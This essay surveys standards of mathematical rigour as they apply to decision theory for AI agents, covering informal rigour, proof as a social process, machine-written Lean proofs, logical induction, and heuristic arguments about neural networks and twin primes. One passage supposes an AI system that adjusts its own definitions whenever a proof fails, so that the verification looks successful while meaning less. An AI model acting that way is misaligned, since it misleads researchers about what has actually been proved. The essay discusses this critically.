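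Another commenter asked whether an agent that follows Thornley's policy would look like a utility maximizer to an observer who saw only its choices. Thornley said that an observer with no information about the agent's preferences could describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. An observer with a little information can detect a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the observer knows that the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. The agent chooses A over B, then trades A for B when allowed to, so it strictly prefers neither. The observer then offers it A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if the agent refuses, it has a gap.

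*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) states a result for a world in which the current state and action fully determine the next state, and the agent values only the state at a fixed final time. Because the setting is written out, a reader can see before reaching the proof that the theorem leaves out chance and anything the agent values before that time.

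## When is an argument short of formal proof good enough?

Almost none of the proofs about agents described so far are formal. Most published mathematics isn't either, so an argument about a decision procedure isn't defective just because nobody has written it out in a formal system. Mathematicians, philosophers and programmers disagree about what such an argument needs instead.

### Arguments that someone could formalize

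In 1986 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane stated an absolute standard of rigor, which a proof meets if it is, or could be written as, a sequence of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. He added that practically nobody writes such proofs, and that mathematicians instead write a sketch detailed enough for "a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mathematicians, had already described a similar practice, in which an author stops when experience suggests that the rest of the translation would only take patience. If readers doubt the text, the author rewrites it in a form closer to a formal proof, until nobody sees any point in going further.

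Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2019) calls this the standard view and almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. The view depends heavily on what "routine" means, which Mac Lane tried to make exact in his 1934 dissertation. He described about twenty steps that recur in proofs, such as substituting a definition or naming an object that exists according to a premise, and specified what each step does to the formulas. An author can then shorten a proof to a list of steps, and a reader who knows the rules can restore the rest without any new ideas.

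The proof about two identical programs meets this standard, but Slepnev's first justification of his proof-based agent does not, because it left a gap at the words "or something" that took some thought to fill.

Hamami names Avigad, Burgess and Weir among the defenders of the standard view, and Hersh, Detlefsen and Larvor among its critics. Hamami answers the obvious objection, that mathematicians judge proofs all the time without translating them into formal proofs, by separating a condition that rigorous proofs ought to meet from an account of how people actually judge them. Defenders must then also claim that whenever mathematicians accept a proof by their usual methods, somebody could routinely translate it. Hamami concludes that the standard view withstands the published criticisms better than it seems to, but that this additional claim depends on a particular picture of how mathematicians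 judge proofs. Examples of judgements that don't fit that picture would count against the claim.

The 2010 proof about programs that search for proofs about themselves may be such an example. A reader accepted it years before Critch stated exact conditions on the formal system for a bounded version of Löb's theorem, and finding those conditions took more than patiently filling in steps. Some critics of the standard view argue that, in mathematics generally, formalizing a proof often means reorganizing it, so an ordinary proof is not simply a formal proof with lines missing.

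Defenders of a formal criterion of rigour also have to choose a formal system, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes any fixed choice awkward. If set theory is the criterion, we presumably accept that set theory is consistent, but a consistent set theory can't prove its own consistency. A defender can translate an argument that assumes this consistency into a stronger system. But then someone has to argue that the stronger system's axioms are acceptable, and a derivation from those axioms can't show that.

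### Kreisel's informal rigour

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that informal arguments could also be exact. He made this case in "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs" (1967). Dean and Kurokawa quote it at length and reconstruct its method in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021).

For Kreisel, formal rigour means setting out rules and checking that a derivation follows them. It can't help anyone choose the rules or the notions they are about. People choose these by analysing a notion they already have and writing down its properties. Informal rigour means doing this as precisely as possible, first discarding the notion's doubtful properties and then using the evident ones to settle questions that would otherwise stay open. Kreisel compared the result to a "philosophical proof".

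Kreisel's best-known example is about logical validity. The sentence "either everything is round or something is not round" is valid, since it stays true whatever things there are and whatever we take "round" to mean. Val(φ) means that the sentence φ is valid in this informal sense, which Kreisel glossed as "φ is true in all structures". A structure consists of objects and an interpretation of the non-logical words. Two other notions, D and V, are exact. D(φ) means that φ is derivable by the usual rules of first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over objects but not over properties of objects. V(φ) means that φ is true in every structure whose objects form a set.

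V looks like a definition of Val, and Kreisel's argument shows that every sentence satisfying V is indeed valid. This needs an argument because V covers only structures that form a set, while set theorists also talk about all sets at once, and standard set theory has no set of all sets. Without the argument, a sentence could conceivably be true in every structure that forms a set but false of the whole universe of sets, and so satisfy V without being valid.

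1. If D(φ), then Val(φ). The basic rules preserve truth in any structure, so anything derived by them is valid. Logicians recognized Gottlob Frege's rules as valid long before anyone had defined V.
2. If Val(φ), then V(φ). A sentence that is true in all structures is true in those that form sets.
3. If V(φ), then D(φ). This is the completeness theorem, which Gödel proved in his dissertation of 1929.
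4. Hence D, Val and V apply to exactly the same first-order sentences.

A sentence true in every set-sized structure is derivable (line 3), and a derivable sentence is true of the universe of sets (line 1), so the worrying sentence can't exist. Only line 3 is a theorem in the usual sense, because lines 1 and 2 contain Val, which has no mathematical definition. The argument uses no facts about Val beyond those two lines.

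Philosophers now call this a squeezing argument. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains why the method rarely works. For example, every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet, so "tall" lies between two exact notions. But many men over five feet are not over seven, so the two notions don't settle exactly who is tall. The method worked for Kreisel because Gödel's completeness theorem shows that his two exact notions cover the same cases.

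Smith also argues that Kreisel's argument shows less than some accounts claim. Everyday ideas about validity don't settle whether "the cup contains water" validly implies "the cup contains H₂O", or whether a contradiction validly implies everything. If we decide that an argument is valid when no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false, then the first implication is invalid and the second is valid. Lines 1 and 2 are evident only after this sharpening. Kreisel's argument shows that this partly sharpened notion already has an exact extension, even though nobody has yet said how large a structure may be, but it doesn't show that people meant this notion all along.

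In the mailing-list post *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Chow (2016) objected that the step from the informal concept to the exact ones is not mathematical. Kreisel more or less concedes this with his phrase "philosophical proof". But anyone who disagrees with the step can still point to the line they reject, which is what we ask of a precise informal argument. For example, an intuitionist, who rejects some classical rules of inference, will deny line 1 for those rules and accept the rest of the argument's form.

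### Proof as a social process

For both Mac Lane and Kreisel, rigour depends on the content of an argument. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that confidence in a theorem comes mainly from what people do with it. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft, and sends it to referees. Readers restate the result in their own terms, generalize it, and use it in other proofs. They come to believe the result if it survives all this.

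Their evidence is a series of failures that other mathematicians corrected without using symbolic logic. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group then obtained the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

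De Millo and colleagues argued against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that a program meets its specification (an exact description of what it should do). The verification of even a small program can run to dozens of pages and contain no idea that anyone would want to explain to a friend. Nobody reads it, so nobody generalizes it or borrows from it, and it never goes through the process that makes theorems credible. Changing one line of the program may also mean redoing the whole verification.

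They had two further objections that don't depend on boredom. The customer's requirements are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. And checking a program against a specification is informative only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers revise the program in light of the specification, or the specification in light of the failure. The more they do this, the less they can learn from the agreement between the two.

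The note accompanying *Letter to the Editor*, a reply published in the same journal that November, says the paper makes excellent observations but rejects its conclusions about verification. It objects that De Millo and colleagues offered a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. The objection is fair, because a proof of one small component can be worth having even if nobody will ever verify De Millo and colleagues' example of a national railway's payroll, with its more than 3,000 pay rates.

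The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. We can prove things about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can tell us whether the machine does what the axioms for its instructions describe. A proof therefore shows only that the machine will give a certain output if it behaves as described. Every theorem about agent() and world() is conditional in this way, but so is the informal reasoning about them, so Fetzer's objection gives no reason to prefer an informal argument to a formal one.

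The social account fits the LessWrong debates fairly well, since readers there found counterexamples and checked proofs line by line. But whether a community scrutinizes an argument depends on whether people find it readable and interesting, which has little to do with whether it is correct. Experts can also all get the same question wrong, as happened with the match between two FairBots.

### Speculation, labels and understanding

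Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn addressed unproved work in 1993, when ideas from theoretical physics were leading to striking mathematical claims without proofs. They accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it as conjecture and leave a good share of the credit for whoever later supplied a proof. If someone announces a theorem but gives only a sketch of the proof, others can't safely build on it and will get little credit for completing it, so work on the whole topic may stall.

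Responding to critics of his work, William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only one way to do so. Early in his career he proved many results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and other people soon left the field. He thought they found it intimidating and hard to enter. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his ways of thinking so that others could prove things too.

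Jaffe and Quinn could approve of the list of open problems in Yudkowsky's 2009 summary of TDT, but they could hardly approve of its claim to have solved most of a family of puzzles by a method that Yudkowsky couldn't fully state. The summary did rather well by Thurston's standard, because it gave Wei Dai, Drescher and Slepnev ideas to work with. It also left several readers unable to tell whether they had understood it. Labeling its speculative claims as speculative would have helped those readers without making it less useful to the others.

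### "Can I make this idea precise?"

In 2012 Slepnev listed common mistakes in thinking about decision theory, starting with his own. He had wasted months disputing the assumptions of Newcomb's problem instead of asking whether they led anywhere interesting. He also saw newcomers rediscover the same few ideas, such as adding randomness to get rid of spurious proofs, and stop once they had the insight. He suggested asking next "Can I make this idea precise?", then working out the first few consequences and checking whether they conflict with what is already known.

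Slepnev's most prominent example was Yudkowsky, who remarked in 2009 that "formally" one would write a certain strategy with a Gödelian diagonal, the device that lets a sentence or program refer to itself. Yudkowsky did not develop the point further. According to Slepnev, anyone who writes the diagonal out has to ask what the resulting program does and how to prove it, and those questions led to most of the later research. He suspected that Yudkowsky had thought the idea was already "at 0.95 formality" and that the rest would be trivial.

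The slogan "cooperate if and only if they cooperate if and only if I cooperate", from these discussions, shows how much the last step can matter. One LessWrong reader worried that a program following it would not even cooperate with itself. Another replied that the slogan is imprecise and compared two versions of it.

- **Version 1.** A cooperates if and only if A() = B().
- **Version 2.** A cooperates if it can prove both "A() = C → B() = C" and "A() = D → B() = D".

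When B always cooperates, Version 1 doesn't determine what A does. If A cooperates, the outputs match, as the rule requires. If A defects, they differ, which also satisfies the rule. The commenter preferred Version 2, which was supposed to cooperate with a copy of itself and defect against any program that ignores its opponent.

But the commenter also insisted that the arrows are material conditionals, which makes the second claim wrong. There are only two actions, so the two conditionals together mean that A() = B(). Let P be this statement, and let B always cooperate. If the formal system proves P, A finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the outputs equal and P true. The system can carry out this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem it proves P, and with a long enough search A cooperates with a program it could safely have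 exploited. The commenter's verdict would be right if the second arrow meant "if A defected, B would defect", which is false of a program that always cooperates. The exchange used the correct technical symbols, but nobody had worked out what they implied.

Also in 2012, the LessWrong contributor orthonormal wrote a series of posts offering a "semi-formal" analysis of decision theories. The posts described agents as programs but left out much of the proof theory. That summer, orthonormal and others tried to formalize the series' preferred agent and found what seemed to be a fatal flaw, which orthonormal announced in a further post. Another post soon followed with proofs that the agent worked after all. The semi-formal analysis was clear enough to formalize, but it did not show whether the idea was right.

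A commenter objected to Slepnev's advice about assumptions, using an example from game theory. The standard theory assumes that players choose independently, so learning A's choice gives you no information about B's. Yudkowsky noticed that this assumption can fail for AI systems, and the commenter asked how he could have passed that insight on without arguing about assumptions.

Slepnev gave part of the credit to Douglas Hofstadter, who had questioned the same assumption earlier. He thought people listened to Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky claimed to have a mathematical analysis, not just an intuition that game theory was wrong. He then allowed an exception for anyone who explores what follows from an alternative assumption and finds something interesting. The commenter explained Yudkowsky's success differently. Hofstadter was writing about people, and it isn't clear that two people reason alike,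 while Yudkowsky could fall back on programs that know each other's source code, where the new assumption is plainly true.

Little of the disagreement remains apart from that exception. Replacing an assumption with another and deriving a result gives other people more to work on than saying that the assumption looks unrealistic. It's also the best way to show that the original assumption mattered.

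### One argument under different standards

The same commenter had found an email from 2002 in which Hal Finney discussed a game between two parties who know they will choose alike. Finney wrote that they are two instances of one deterministic calculation, and that the better of the two possible outcomes is for both to cooperate. The commenter had agreed at the time, but neither of them took the idea further, and the commenter forgot about the email for years.

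Finney's argument is essentially the one about two identical programs. By the routine-formalization standard, it is rigorous except for its conclusion that A *should* cooperate, because choosing a formal meaning for "should" isn't routine.

Informal rigour doesn't settle which choice is right if we base a squeezing argument on two principles that each seem evident to many people. The first gives a sufficient condition, that an action is right if the provable implications give it the highest payoff. The second gives a necessary condition, that an action is right only if no other action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Cooperating with a copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the first and violates the second, so anyone who accepts both must conclude that cooperating is right and not right. Kreisel's argument avoids this contradiction because whatever meets its sufficient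 condition also meets its necessary one. For right choice, we have to give up at least one of the two principles.

Smith's diagnosis of validity fits this case well, because the everyday notion of a right choice isn't sharp enough for the argument to start. Cooperation follows in one line if we sharpen the notion to "the best output for the program that both players run", but defection follows just as directly if we sharpen it to "the best act, holding the other player's act fixed".

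The implications meet the social standard. Nobody seriously disputes them, and researchers have generalized them to programs with different code, which is the sort of use that De Millo and colleagues regarded as a reason for confidence. But philosophers have discussed what A should do for about fifty years without reaching agreement. There may still be an answer, but nobody can appeal to general acceptance to support one.

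Slepnev would probably be least troubled by the missing conclusion, because he asks whether an idea leads to something precise, and this one led to FairBot. An engineer with two real machines would instead doubt the first line of the argument, because a hardware fault in one could make identical programs give different outputs.

Applying these standards leads to the same judgment of the mathematics but different judgments of the claim about what the agent should do. Presenting the whole argument as proved therefore claims too much, but it is also wrong to dismiss the whole argument as informal, because any logic student could formalize the mathematical part.

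### When machines write the proofs

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and hours later gets 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They wrote that fully automatic verification was out of the question and that a verifier given any real program would always return "NOT VERIFIED". The Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues are much longer than this imaginary proof, and language models wrote most of them. The programs they describe are small and idealized, so they don't refute the doubts about verifying payroll systems. But the objection that such proofs are unreadable has lost most of its force, because Lean's kernel checks them and nobody has to read them.

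People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, where an error can survive every mechanical check.

Suppose a researcher wants theorems about perfect predictors. She lets agents see the prediction before they act, so she models an agent A as a function that takes a prediction and returns an action. She then defines a perfect predictor as a function P such that, for every agent A,

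P(A) = A(P(A)).

In words, the agent sees P's prediction and then does what P predicted. No function P fits this definition, although it looks reasonable, because "every agent" includes one that sees the prediction and does the opposite, which makes the equation false whatever P predicts. From the assumption that P is a perfect predictor, a formal system can therefore prove that every agent who takes both boxes gets a million dollars, and also that none does. Lean would correctly accept both proofs, because every step is valid.

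A careful person writing the proof by hand would probably notice that it never mentions the boxes. An automatic prover does not avoid such proofs, and may find this one first because it is short. The proof resembles the spurious proofs that misled agents, but its false premise comes from a slip in a definition, and it misleads the researcher.

When proofs are easy to produce, slips of this kind are also easy to look for. She can have the prover search for a single example that satisfies her assumptions, and in this case there is none. She can also have it try to prove the negation of her theorem from the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. Restricting the definition to agents who can't see the prediction removes the problem, because P can then output what each agent does.

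These tests detect assumptions that nothing satisfies, but not assumptions that describe the wrong situation. For example, both programs for MacAskill's Bomb case are consistent, and a prover could establish the best policy for each. Someone still has to judge informally which program describes the case correctly, and De Millo and colleagues said nobody could avoid that kind of step.

Their point about independence has also become more pressing. If an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, and adjusts a definition whenever a proof fails, the agreement between them is weak evidence that the theorem means what its title suggests. It would be better to fix the definitions first and test them on cases with known answers. For instance, a definition of a fair decision problem should include Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem and exclude a world that measures the agent's running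 time. A second reader who hasn't seen the original question can then translate the formal statement back into English, and the researcher can compare that translation with what she meant to ask.

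## What can replace proof when a proof is out of reach?

A perfect prover cannot help when the shortest proof is too long to find. An agent may have a minute to predict the output of a program that takes a year to run. People who want to know what a trained neural network will do are in a similar position, because nobody wrote its decision procedure, although they can inspect every number in it. They still need an estimate, and researchers have looked for exact rules for making one.

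### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Wei Dai's 2009 decision theory needed probabilities for mathematical facts but left the method of producing them as a black box. Ordinary probability theory can't supply them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a computer that runs a known program. You may be unsure of its output because you didn't see the input, which might depend on a coin toss. Or you may know everything about the program but not have done the calculation, for instance if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. You have to observe how the coin landed, but you can work out whether the digit is even by thinking. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

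By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose B, the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, since any statement materially implies a true one, so you must be as sure of B as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same laws require you to give it probability 0. Either way, they rule out a probability of about 10%, which is the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

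Applying the law only after somebody has proved the implication gives no guidance about what to believe beforehand. The Dutch book argument, the standard defence of the laws of probability, has the same defect. If you haven't computed the digit, a bookmaker who has can sell you bets that guarantee you a loss, so only a reasoner who already knows all of mathematics is safe.

### A market in mathematical statements

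Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices.

- **The deductive process** publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
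- **A trader** is a strategy for buying and selling, based on the prices so far. A program must be able to work out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- **Exploitation** means that the trader's possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. To value its holdings on a given day, we consider every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

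A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it, and a reasoner whose prices form such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked $10 by then. Each share is now certain to be worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market.

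A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the system proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. At least one of the statements is true in every permitted assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would instead be a prediction market for provability. Shares in a statement and in its negation would then both be worthless if neither had a proof. Under the actual criterion, such statements can have probabilities above zero, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 in the limit.

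Some statements are about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trade to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

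"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm merges a growing list of traders into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list and capping what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The merged trader's total gains therefore stay bounded, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

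### An uncomputed digit of π

Suppose a new statement each day says that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. A logical inductor's price for each day's statement approaches 10 cents as the days go on. If the price stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell shares and wait for the digits to be computed. It would pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, earning 5 cents a share on average. It could limit its risk by capping the number of shares outstanding at once.

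The theorem assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Most people expect this to be true of π, but it is still an assumption. The 10% price is also temporary, because each statement's price goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has settled it.

Logical inductors also learn patterns that have exceptionally long proofs. For example, a slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input. Running the program on any single input proves the claim for that input, but may take years. A logical inductor learns to give the claim about input n a probability near 1 by day n, however long the run would take. It also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even while it can't tell which output is right. Garrabrant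 and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

An agent needs rules that can replace proof when it has to act before another program finishes running. Nobody in the 2009 debates could offer such rules.

### No guarantee for day 23

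In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey all the laws of probability. Theorems get probability 1, refutable statements get 0, and undecidable statements get something strictly in between. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. Traders can make a lot of money that day, but only a finite amount, so they don't exploit the market. The same is true if you do this on any finite number of days. So the criterion gives no assurance to an agent that has to make its most important decision on day 23.

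No program can calculate, in general, how long to wait before trusting the prices. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin and output a day after which, if the statement is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by running two searches at once.

1. The first search looks for a proof of the statement.
2. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the day the program names for that margin, on which the price is still too low.
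3. If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does.
4. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds.

One search always succeeds and gives the answer. But no program can decide which statements are theorems of a system as strong as Peano arithmetic, so no program can identify the days.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related objection, that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. Garrabrant and colleagues had conceded much of this, calling their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They defended the criterion by pointing out how much follows from it. Of the seventeen properties they listed that earlier writers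 had wanted in such a reasoner, they designed the algorithm to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm lacks at least three of the remaining five, including efficiency.

The defence is valid but limited. The criterion can disqualify a design, since a reasoner that overprices the digits of π for ever is exploitable, but it can't certify a real system, which runs for only finitely many days. Part of this limitation comes from the problem itself, because the argument about the two searches applies to every logical inductor, however well built.

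A logical inductor isn't a complete agent. It doesn't choose which statements are worth thinking about, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its treatment of counterpossibles "interesting but unclear". An agent that assigns good probabilities to mathematical statements can still refuse to cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem.

### Rewards instead of prices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) start from decisions instead of statements. They note that the usual theories of rational choice assume an agent can do every relevant computation, which leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Games are the obvious example, because each player is part of the environment that the others predict.

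"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" considers an agent that faces a series of decisions and has hypotheses that predict rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high rewards come true.

This rule would help an agent that repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. One simple hypothesis is that the agent should take the $10 and will get a reward of 10. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and when the test pays 10, it has a reason to keep following it. A spurious proof that the $10 is worth nothing can mislead an agent only if it stops the agent from ever taking the $10.

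The remedy requires decisions that recur and tests that the agent survives. MacAskill's Bomb has neither, because you choose only once and a wrong choice kills you. A rare test can also mislead, as with the security guard who steals only as an experiment. And testing "infinitely often" doesn't determine when the next test will come, so a version of the day 23 problem arises for this theory too.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies such agents can converge to in games with each other. Folk theorems in game theory typically show that many different outcomes can be stable. We can learn from such a result what rational agents might end up doing, but not which outcome they will reach, so Wei Dai's 2009 question about how to select between two equilibria remains open.

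### Proofs about small trained networks

Both theories describe reasoners that receive feedback forever, but someone examining a neural network wants to know about that particular network before using it. The network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process has adjusted until the outputs score well. Its output on a given input is still a mathematical fact, so one can try to prove things about the network.

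Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network answers correctly on at least 90% of inputs", for very small transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Each one in the paper had a single layer and had learned to output the largest of K numbers.

The most direct proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof long. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4 numbers per input, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies that by 64. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. One could then check that it gives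 more attention to the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 pairs, and that it copies each number correctly. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions. But the shorter proof leaves out some details of the network and has to assume the worst case for them, so the accuracy it proves is usually lower than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding of a network and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the tightness of a bound, meaning how close it comes to the true accuracy, can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents a general test in which a researcher turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed bound. A good explanation yields a tight bound from a short proof. The test is useful because plausible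 explanations of a network are much easier to produce than to check.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A real network only approximately follows the algorithm in the explanation, and its small deviations show no pattern that would shorten the proof. A worst-case proof must assume they all push in the harmful direction. For example, 100 deviations of 0.01 each add up to 1 at worst, but if their directions are independent, their sum is typically around 0.1. The proof must use the larger figure, and the gap widens as networks grow. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

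### How many twin primes are there below a million?

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) had already proposed studying such guarantees in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument, in their sense, estimates a quantity by treating things as independent until somebody points out a connection. They stress that the idea is old and that they aim to make its rules exact.

For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. But we can estimate how many there are up to a given number by presuming that the primality of x and that of x + 2 are independent. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so under this presumption both are prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Summing this from 2 to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

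Then somebody points out that x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two independent numbers would both be odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so we double the estimate. We then correct for divisibility by 3. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, while x and x + 2 do so only when x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4. Each larger prime brings a similar but smaller correction.

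| Connections taken into account | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 24% too low |
| Division by 2 | 12,490 | 53% too high |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,370 | 15% too high |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 | 8% too high |
| Division by every prime | 8,250 | 1% too high |

The true count is 8,169. The final estimate is very close, but it doesn't prove anything about the count. It still depends on the assumption that the two numbers have no further connection, so anyone who finds one can revise the estimate.

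Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that can estimate any quantity from a list of arguments. Its estimate would take account of all the arguments. They propose coherence conditions for such an algorithm and describe a simple candidate, but it is inadequate. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments.

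A valid proof stays valid when you add another true premise, but in the table, adding a true observation about odd and even numbers made the estimate worse and would have misled anyone who stopped there. Someone who wanted a low figure could mention division by 3 and leave out division by 2, which gives about 4,690. By choosing which arguments to mention, they could get estimates anywhere from 4,690 to 12,490 without saying anything false.

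For twin primes, the remedy is to agree beforehand on which primes an estimate must take into account. If everyone must include all primes up to some limit, nobody can choose which ones to include, and the estimates converge as the limit rises. Nobody has a comparable list of what an estimate about a neural network must take into account.

### When the estimate is badly wrong

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971. A rough reconstruction for fourth powers starts with whole numbers a and b between X and 2X. There are about X² such pairs, and a⁴ + b⁴ is of the order of X⁴. Fourth powers of that size are roughly 4X³ apart, so the chance that the sum is also a fourth power is about 1 in 4X³. The expected number of solutions is therefore about 1/(4X). This number halves every time X doubles,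 so the expected total beyond any large X is tiny, which is consistent with the theorem.

The same reasoning fails for cubes. There are again about X² pairs, but cubes of that size are only about 3X² apart. The expected number of solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ is then roughly the same for every doubling of X, so the total should be infinite. But Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. We can't tell from the calculation alone that it works for fourth powers and fails for cubes.

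The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group to which Christiano, Neyman and Xu belonged, accepts that heuristic estimates can fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, says they can perform terribly and claims only that when one fails, a better heuristic argument exists that explains the failure and repairs the estimate. For cubes, that argument would use the algebraic structure behind Euler's proof. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says heuristic arguments are hopeless, but it doesn't help a person who has to rely on an estimate before anyone has found the repair.

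### The no-coincidence conjecture

The claim that every such failure has an explanation is open to question. Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why. In 2025 Eric Neyman published a precise version of this principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

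It concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length so that no two inputs give the same output. Let the strings have 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 2<sup>20</sup> inputs, or about a million, end in 10 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in 10 zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e<sup>−1024</sup>, which is less than 1 in 10<sup>444</sup>.

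Some circuits have the property anyway. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The reason is short and easy to state. Neyman conjectured that there is always a reason of some manageable length. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program that receives a circuit and a string of advice, with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept.
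- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and the checker is less strict than a proof checker. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. We expect one case where an input and its output both end in n zeros, so the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept the circuits with no such case, and the only available reason is that the first n bits don't change. That reason applies equally to the other 63%, so the checker will accept them too. The existence of a checker that was always right would amount to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists don't believe. NP = coNP is roughly the claim that if there are short proofs that a search can succeed, there are also short proofs when it can't.

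Neyman's first attempt used circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy because a checker could try some random inputs and ignore the advice. In the final version, exceptions are so rare for large n that a checker won't find them by trying random inputs, so it needs the advice.

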